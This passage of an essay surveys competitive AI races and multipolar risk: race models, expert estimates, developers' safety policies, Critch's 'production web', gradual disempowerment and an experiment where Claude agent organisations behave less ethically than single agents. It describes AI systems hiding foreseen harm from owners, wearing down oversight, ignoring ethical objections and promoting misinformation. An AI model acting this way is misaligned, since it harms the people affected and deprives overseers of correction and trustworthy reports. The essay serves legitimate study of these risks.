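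Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this fitted AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each is equally likely to win.

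Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The AI would work with probability s whichever team won, and the team values its own success e more than a rival's, so winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The gain is therefore εse/μ. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

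s = μ / (ne), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Some examples show how quickly it changes:

| Teams (n) | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

No team in the model is reckless or wants a disaster. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team has an expected value of 0.04 (a one-fifth chance of winning, times a one-fifth chance that its AI works). If all five chose complete safety, each would win a fifth of the time and have an expected value of 0.2. But any team that expected the others to be completely safe could gain by lowering its own safety, so the teams do not all remain completely safe without an agreement.

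The same payoffs apply to the military example. If commanders who take the 10 per cent risk are sure to win when they avoid the disaster, taking the risk is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 1 − 0.99e. The gamble looks better whenever e is above about 0.1, that is, whenever losing the war is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows its own capability is low will take risks to make up for it. If all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the second team allows, so its safety is that lead divided by e, again up to 1. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everything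 is public. AI companies now publish their scores on shared tests, so the present is closer to the public case than to the no-information case, which seemed realistic in 2013.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The model depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that making a system safer slows its development. If a safer system took no longer to build, no team would gain by skimping on safety, and every team would choose complete safety. The second is that finishing first matters a great deal. Only the winner's AI counts in the model, so a team that finishes a day late gets nothing. In an ordinary market, several companies can share the customers for years, and a small lead is worth less.

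The model also leaves out regulators, courts and customers who could punish a careless team, and it does not let teams make binding agreements, so it may overstate the danger of the race. But it could also understate the danger, because it assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their systems are. A real team that underestimated the danger would take more risk than the formula predicts.

Adding competitors doesn't always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce it, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. So the model can't show that fewer AI companies would always be safer, and it can't show how likely a disaster is. But it shows that competitors who all want a safe result can end up with a dangerous one, and it identifies the conditions that make this worse. Armstrong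 and colleagues suggested building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a more recent attempt to measure the danger. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

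For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Assuming no new measures aimed at AI, competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score in the study. On average, participants put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent.

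Saeri and colleagues gave this average a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent. The interval indicates how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how likely these experts are to be right. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and only 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When all participants could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics didn't reach the top five. People who specialise in a danger may understand it better, but they may also have specialised in it because it already worried them. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

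It is also unclear what the participants were counting, because competition causes damage only through something else, such as a system released too early, and most of those things had their own entries on the list. One participant raised the scores for competition after deciding that many severe scenarios could be traced back to it. Another counted the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, reasoning that companies compete to keep users engaged. Adding the 16.6 per cent for competition to the 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore count the same catastrophe twice.

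When participants imagined that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to about 7 per cent, while their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell only to 12 per cent. One participant thought that developers could calm the race quite easily, for instance by forming a mutual insurance company that would set minimum standards and police its members. This is more hopeful than most writing about AI races. But Saeri and colleagues point out that high estimates have more room to fall, and they left the pragmatic efforts undefined, so participants may have had quite different policies in mind.

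The study is reasonable evidence that people who know the subject take competition seriously and think it can be reduced. It can't show how often races end in catastrophe, because nobody has data on that.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers' policies show how they plan to behave under competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

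The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one company has released a dangerous system, each later company can truthfully say that a similar release adds little to the danger. The promise to stay more protective does set a limit, but if that means more protective than the careless rival, the limit falls whenever the most careless company lowers its standards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists: measures it would take regardless of what other companies did, and measures it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to take alone. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and cited an executive's remark that unilateral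 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of early December, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

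An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in relation to competitors. Two of the commitments concern highly capable models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
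- If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worries people who write about races. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases that are not on the list. The first commitment resembles the public version of the 2013 model, in which the leader is as careful as its lead allows.

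Anthropic (2026) attributed the revision to competition, but also to the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and to a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the safeguards more capable models might need were beyond any single company, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company also has an interest in blaming its rivals when it weakens a promise. The revision is therefore good evidence that a leading developer uses competition to justify its decisions, but weaker evidence that competition forced the change.

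The same announcement contains evidence for a race in the other direction. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also built filters to block help with biological weapons, similar to Anthropic's earlier ones. Anthropic found that it could maintain this level of protection on its own. So far, developers have copied one another's easier safeguards and have become less willing to promise the more demanding ones.

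### Slowing down together

If no company can risk slowing down alone, several could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes this difficult. Antitrust rules exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay new AI models could closely resemble that, even if its purpose was safety.

Semafor reported that, around the time Anthropic revised its policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself unless regulators were involved. Governments could help, for example, by exempting safety agreements from antitrust rules or by setting the limits themselves.

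An exemption from antitrust law might let companies agree on precautions that none could risk taking alone. It might also let the leading companies agree on a pace of development that suits them and present it as a safety measure. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

Amodei has since moved toward that solution. Anthropic announced in October that it was preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI research and the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the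 companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced development.

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law or for its rivals. On 30 November it delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in general release, which is a smaller sacrifice than a pause in training. In 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote that the values of safety-minded employees "do not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. This was too strong, since Anthropic still chose to hold back a product in the middle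 of a race. But six weeks is a short time, and the delay doesn't show how long any company would wait while its rivals caught up.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

One objection is that this argument may be self-fulfilling. A government that keeps hearing about an AI race may decide that it has to win, and a company can describe its rivals as reckless to excuse its own haste. In the model, safety depends on enmity, meaning how much each team minds losing, and talk can change that. With two teams and μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts safety from 1 to 0.5, although the technology has not changed.

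There is some evidence for this. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". The clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies also depend on what each company believes about the others. In a close contest, a company that thinks its rivals are more careless than they are may drop precautions it could have kept without falling behind.

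But keeping quiet about AI races would not remove the incentives behind them. Uber's engineers switched off a brake because of their own careers and market, without needing a theory of AI races. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also note that structural risks are shared, so rivals can all gain by reducing them. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol (which protects the ozone layer) as cases where governments did this for a time. Leaders would have had no reason to negotiate if they had never heard the problem described.

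The objection is stronger against some descriptions of the race than against studying it. It matters whether a writer tells leaders that they must win or that everyone may lose. The word "race" is misleading if there is no finish line and several companies can share the benefits. If researchers keep insisting that values can't survive competition, they may also discourage the people inside companies who are trying to slow things down.

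### What technical researchers can do about it

A more practical objection is that ML researchers have very little influence over competition. They don't set the strategies of large companies or negotiate between the United States and China. A student who could have worked on alignment might spend years writing about arms races without affecting one. On this view, races may well be dangerous, but diplomats and legislators should deal with them, and adding them to ML safety only distracts people with rarer skills.

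This objection is partly about the division of labour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the people already working on AI risk, and did not ask engineers to change jobs. A field can include a subject without every member working on it. The objection is stronger if money and positions are limited, because each social scientist may then take the place of an engineer.

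The better reply is the one from the 2021 agenda, that technical work can make the race itself less dangerous by making safety cheaper. A small change to the model shows how. Suppose each unit of safety costs k units of speed instead of one, so that a team's score is c − ks. The same reasoning then gives:

s = μ / (kne), again up to 1

With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 when k, the speed a team gives up per unit of safety, is 1. If researchers halve k, safety rises to 0.4, and if they cut k to a fifth, every team chooses complete safety. The teams are no more willing to give up speed than before, but they get more safety for the same loss of speed.

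The past two years give this reply some support. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were affordable, and other companies built similar ones. Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguards only where the cost is comparable, so a researcher who makes a safeguard cheaper also brings it within the promise. Technical researchers can also contribute to agreements. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that any agreement would need, among other things, technical means to monitor compliance. Without them, each side has to trust the other to comply.

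However, more efficient safety methods cannot remove the trade-off between safety and speed for every precaution. Some precautions, such as longer testing or delaying the training of a system, consist of taking more time, and research can do little to shorten them. Others, such as protection from the best state hackers, may need help from governments. For precautions like these, companies will need rules or agreements that also bind their competitors.

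## The argument that fixing models is not enough

Even a company with no rivals and unlimited time might not be able to make AI safe by working only on its models. A model-level fix is a safety measure that developers apply to the AI model itself, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. People who doubt that such fixes are enough make three separate claims. The first is that a model often lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The second is that people can use advances in technical safety to cause harm. The third, and boldest, is that AI systems can each do what their owners want and still produce a disaster together. These claims need different evidence, and a person could consistently accept one and reject the others.

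### What a model cannot know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that models lack the context needed to tell whether their output will be used for harm. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into opening a harmful file or web page. The message itself is an ordinary email that might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harmful part is whatever the link leads to, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing.

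They found the same problem in biology and propaganda. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials and keep cells alive in a laboratory, and most questions about these steps are general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can use a model that never states a falsehood by asking it to summarise real news stories and then adding misleading context.

They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They also listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nude images, because people lose much less from that than from a ban on emails.

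This concession suggests a more general rule. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the extra harm from answering a malicious one, and B the benefit of answering an honest one. Refusing is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose one email request in 1,000 is malicious, and answering it does 100 times as much harm as answering an honest one does good. The expected harm is about a tenth of the expected benefit, so the model should write the email. Now suppose only one question in 100,000 about a dangerous virus is malicious, but answering it does ten million times as much harm as answering an honest one does good. The expected harm is about 100 times the expected benefit, so the model should refuse, even though nearly everyone who asks is honest. These numbers are invented, but they show that a model can have a sensible policy without knowing who is asking. The policy will be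 wrong in individual cases, and when the harm is moderate and honest uses are common, it will allow most of the misuse.

Cullen's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers need skill to decide which goes where. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is close to this and more moderate than their title suggests, since they did not say that training models to refuse is useless.

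They advise putting most defences against misuse where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A company that runs its own model can also review an account's past activity, which is easier than judging each request as it comes because hundreds of requests reveal more than one. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer has a reason not to look very hard. If it finds a dangerous use it can't prevent, it has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

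Since 2024, models have gained more context because many now carry out long tasks instead of answering single questions. A model that writes the phishing email, builds the false web page and collects the passwords has enough evidence to recognize the attack. But an attacker can divide the work into separate requests. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a small hacking group that meets unfamiliar software and would normally give up. An AI system explains how the software is built, interprets some logs and adapts some existing code. Each request is permissible, but together the answers make the attack feasible. He also cites research showing that people can assemble harmful information from individually safe responses. More capable models may therefore improve the detection of careless criminals much more than that of careful ones.

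### Safety research in the wrong hands

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a 2024 essay that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and how they use it. An AI that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous AI. Tools for understanding a model's inner workings help developers find faults, but also build more powerful models sooner. An AI that only makes true statements will give true answers to someone with bad intentions.

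Critch also rejected the common division of research into work that makes AI safer and work that makes it more capable. Companies want systems that do what customers ask, so they quickly turn progress in alignment into products. He doesn't think this is always bad. Faster progress could be safer in some circumstances, because very powerful AI that arrived later might have a large stock of unused computing power to exploit. He advised technical researchers to think through how particular people and companies will use their results. This goes beyond Hendrycks and Mazeika's check for capability gains, which doesn't consider who will use a safety method.

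One reader objected that Critch's conclusion follows from particular beliefs about AI, although he presented it as the correction of a mistake. If an AI obeys a bad person and causes a catastrophe, Critch counts this against alignment research, whereas the reader would say that alignment succeeded and something else went wrong. That difference depends on how alignment is defined, but the practical disagreement is about how likely each danger is. Someone who thinks the main danger is an AI that nobody can direct should welcome research on obedience, even if it speeds up development and some users are malicious, while someone who mainly fears the people giving the orders should be more cautious.

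The objection is right about what Critch has shown. Almost any useful discovery can do harm in some circumstances, so the possibility of misuse doesn't make a line of research bad on balance. Critch's claim that safety advances "almost always" bring powerful AI closer is more substantial, but he supported it with observation and argument rather than measurements.

Another reader suggested an exception for research that improves safety culture, such as public demonstrations that someone can strip a model of its safeguards. A third replied that these demonstrations help because they are public, and that a shady company could use the same technique in private. That exchange supports Critch, since the technique is the same whether it is used publicly or privately. Großmann mentions a more direct example, an argument by West and Aydin that better alignment can make a model easier to corrupt. The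 more sharply a model separates good behaviour from bad, the clearer the distinction an attacker can reverse.

### The production web

In the cases described so far, somebody had bad intentions or used a good tool poorly. Critch had earlier described a catastrophe that requires neither, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems exist and none dominates.

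His main story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

The most automated companies then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than companies run by people. Firms in mining, construction, electricity and robotic manufacturing can soon supply everything the others need. Critch called this network the production web. Within a few years its companies replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and goods become so cheap that lawyers struggle to show that anyone has been harmed.

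Board members begin to wonder whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

Critch told the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, some citizens demand a shutdown, and governments find they couldn't carry it out without a civil war. Every version ends the same way because the competition to produce more continues. He compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.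 It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan.

Critch therefore expected that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough. He thought people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure and create ways for companies to cooperate. He called these measures complementary to aligning individual systems.

### Bargaining failure or hidden misalignment

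Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, asked why any of these companies would pursue production for its own sake. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would still automate, trade quickly and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including their own survival. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it as to build the next factory. Christiano also wondered why an AI chief executive that was on the board's side would not simply tell its members where things were heading.

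Critch answered by describing how oversight might disappear. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board would prefer that all of them stopped giving up oversight in this way, but they fail to agree to stop, partly because competition law discourages such agreements. On this account, the main failure is in bargaining between companies.

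Christiano replied that such a system would be plainly misaligned. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they really want. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, so an AI could be highly aligned and still lose a little alignment with each concession. Christiano was also willing to describe alignment in degrees, but he considered this AI very poorly aligned.

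This is partly a disagreement about the word "misaligned". It is more useful to ask whether the AI tells its owners that its actions will eventually kill them. If it foresees this and keeps quiet, Christiano is right to call it misaligned. If it warns them clearly and they tell it to continue because their rivals are continuing, the AI has done its job and the people are at fault. Critch's first version of the story contains hidden misalignment, because the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody fully understands. His later account, in which boards give up oversight one step at a time, depends less on hidden misalignment.

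They also disagreed about the cost of remaining loyal to human owners. Critch feared that companies which cared only about growth would overtake the rest. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human purposes. By the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger, he estimated, the generous owner's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is even smaller:

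Share kept = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried about the early period, when a small advantage in speed might let one company or country pressure the others into copying it before anyone saw a reason to negotiate. Christiano's calculation doesn't settle this, because he assumed owners would keep their property while they fell behind. Christiano acknowledged that war or expropriation could take it from them much faster.

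Another participant argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and leaders have so far avoided nuclear war for similar reasons. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at no more than about 3 per cent. Both figures are personal estimates that nobody in the discussion had the data to test.

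A further variation involves no greed or deceit. Governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are well-intentioned but bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation and sincerely persuade their governments that this is the safest policy. An incident then sets off a war too fast for anyone to stop. The participant who trusted governments doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to incompetent systems, or that very capable systems would forecast so badly. But leaders might assume that a system that outperforms people at most tasks does so at this one too. The example shows that an AI needs good judgement as well as good intentions, though improving its judgement is also technical work.

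Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field at the time, thought the story was plausible only if alignment and coordination both failed, so fixing either would help a great deal. He thought the choice between them mattered less for most people than which one interested them more. But he guessed that, all else equal, intent alignment was then the better use of effort for technical research. This is compatible with most of Critch's account and with broadening safety, because it concerns what the next technical researcher should work on, not what a lawyer or diplomat should. Critch thought the next deep thinker should work on bargaining, because companies already have commercial reasons to make AI do what they want.

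### Who is accountable when nobody is in charge

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, placed the production web within a wider classification of societal-scale risks. They sorted harms by the accountability and intentions of the technology's makers, using a series of yes-or-no questions so that every case would fit into a category.

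| Type of risk | Who is responsible, and what they intended |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable for the technology |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
| Wilful indifference | The creators foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect |
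| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals meant to cause harm |
| State weaponisation | A government meant to cause harm |

Technical alignment helps most directly when a system turns out worse than its creators expected. It does little to stop creators who foresee harm and accept it, and it may help those who intend harm. This supports the broadening, although the classification doesn't show how likely each of the six types of risk is. Critch and Russell themselves warn that a complete classification can be useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered date.

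Their real-world example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can together cause harm that nobody planned. But it lasted only minutes and people could still switch the systems off, whereas the production web takes years and ends with people unable to do so.

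They also revised the story so that the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their AI systems learned by imitating human business leaders. This explains why a company might keep expanding after expansion had stopped benefiting anyone. But a system that copies the habits of managers instead of serving the interests of owners is misaligned, so the revision makes the story more believable by adding the misalignment that Christiano suspected was there all along.

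### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning from companies to society as a whole in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025). They argued that people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an attempt by AI to seize power. In the economy, AI would replace people as workers and then as decision-makers. In culture, it would produce most of what people read and watch. Governments would depend on it to run their affairs and might stop needing their citizens' participation. These institutions would gradually stop serving people, and the change might be irreversible.

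Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made the main objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thought the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment relied on misaligned AI or ended with a few humans in power. If AI systems serve their owners, the owners remain in control, though most other people may not. He accepted one of the paper's points about culture, that ideas have so far had to keep people alive and productive to spread, and that this limit would disappear once nobody needed human labour.

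One of the paper's authors replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing roughly what the AI's developer wants and approves of, he thought people could still be disempowered. They might own shares in automated companies, but they would rely on the state to protect that property, and the state would no longer need them. Formal control can also become empty, as in Britain, where the state still collects taxes in the king's name but the king no longer decides how to spend them.

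A reader pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up powers with these examples in mind. The history looks more like a series of takeovers than a slow drift. This makes it weak evidence that people would lose control without noticing, though it does show that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

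Another supporter of the hypothesis offered a thought experiment in which two teams of people and AI systems compete. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. He expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. A critic replied that, if alignment is solved, the second team's AI can pursue power just as hard and still let its people decide how to use that power. The main extra cost is keeping the people alive, and feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world output.

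The critic then supposed that alignment is not solved and that the second team stops for a month to work on it. The second team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind the first to three months ahead. To win despite the pause, it must be more than one month ahead, and the chance of that is 2/6. If the month's work has an even chance of succeeding, the team wins with its people in control only one time in six, instead of one time in two. The critic attributed this loss to the difficulty of alignment. That is fair, but the other team's unwillingness to wait is just as necessary to the result, because if that team waited, the second team would lose no ground by pausing.

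The strength of the hypothesis therefore depends on which risks remain once AI systems are technically aligned. Concentrated power is still a very bad outcome for most people, and an AI that reliably does what its owner wants does nothing to prevent it. Davidson's objection counts against the prediction that all humans will lose control, but it supports the wider field's interest in who controls AI.

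Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, raised a different objection, that these accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice and resist. Workers may organise and voters may turn against AI. How people interpret AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He expects serious conflict before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will act on what they think is coming.

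This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but not necessarily a good outcome, because resistance may come too late or lead to violence. Critch had allowed for this in the version of his story where citizens demand a shutdown that their governments can't deliver. Jedlička claims that the future could unfold in more ways than such scenarios include, but he doesn't estimate how many of them end well.

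### A consultancy staffed by Claude

These arguments mostly concern a future economy, but researchers can already test whether groups of AI agents behave worse than single ones. An agent here is a language model with a role and the ability to act, for instance by sending emails or writing code. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Anthropic, ran such a test in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, mainly with Anthropic's models. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published constitution that describes how they should behave.

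The researchers set up two kinds of organisation. One was a consultancy, in which three to sixteen agents acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another to write a business proposal. Its ten tasks came from real cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one task, the agents had to propose ways to raise a regional bank's profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued that goal through discriminatory lending and later paid a settlement of more than $300 million. For comparison, the researchers gave a single agent the same task and list of roles, and had it imagine the discussion among them.

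The software team had two tasks. One was to choose 50 news articles to maximize views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored these tasks by running the finished code on new data. For the consultancy, a language model scored each proposal on business value and agreement with principles drawn from the constitution.

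With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, they scored 2.92 points lower on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points after every refusal was removed. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also rated the organisations lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

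Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces and did not pass on ethical limits, so an agent calculating financial projections had no reason to think about discrimination. Some agents with a broader view objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent designed a method that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced method but approved the plan without comment.

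The gap in ethics scores between organisations and single agents varied little across 90 consultancies that differed in size, hierarchy and connections. It varied much more when the researchers changed the model. The next table shows how far the organisations scored below single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
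| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap between single agents and organisations in the consultancy and the sepsis task, although nobody redesigned the organisations. In the news task, it improved both equally, so the gap stayed the same. But the consultancy's lead over single agents on business value shrank from 0.550 with Opus 4.1 to 0.062 with Opus 4.5. A company that cared only about the business score would have a reason to keep using the Opus 4.1 organisation.

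The researchers found a similar gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general one with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a team. The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so they can't say how often groups act unethically in ordinary use. Their agents cooperated towards a shared goal, whereas the companies in Critch's scenario compete. The experiment supports his general point about groups, but it doesn't test whether competition would lead to a production web.

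### Whether alignment composes

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, drew a much broader conclusion from studies of this kind. He argued in November 2026 that "alignment does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a group. Researchers could try to align the group, but the same difficulty would return when it dealt with people, companies and governments, so someone would have to establish alignment again at each level.

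Großmann also argued that human values are too varied and changeable to serve as a fixed target, and that nobody can guarantee an AI will meet a target in every situation. If a system behaves well 99.99 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of getting through 10,000 uses without a failure is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. Over a million uses, the chance is practically zero. People therefore need ways to catch and repair failures, although most are small and a catastrophe is not bound to follow.

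Großmann is logically right that aligning each AI system doesn't guarantee a good outcome when the systems interact. Suppose two companies each have an AI that serves its owner perfectly. Each owner gains 3 if both companies are cautious and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, its owner gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Haste is better for each owner whatever the other company does, so without an enforceable agreement both AIs choose it, and both owners end up with 1 instead of 3 even though neither AI has failed its owner. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, so he and Großmann differ mainly over how often capable systems would fail to make the agreement that both owners want.

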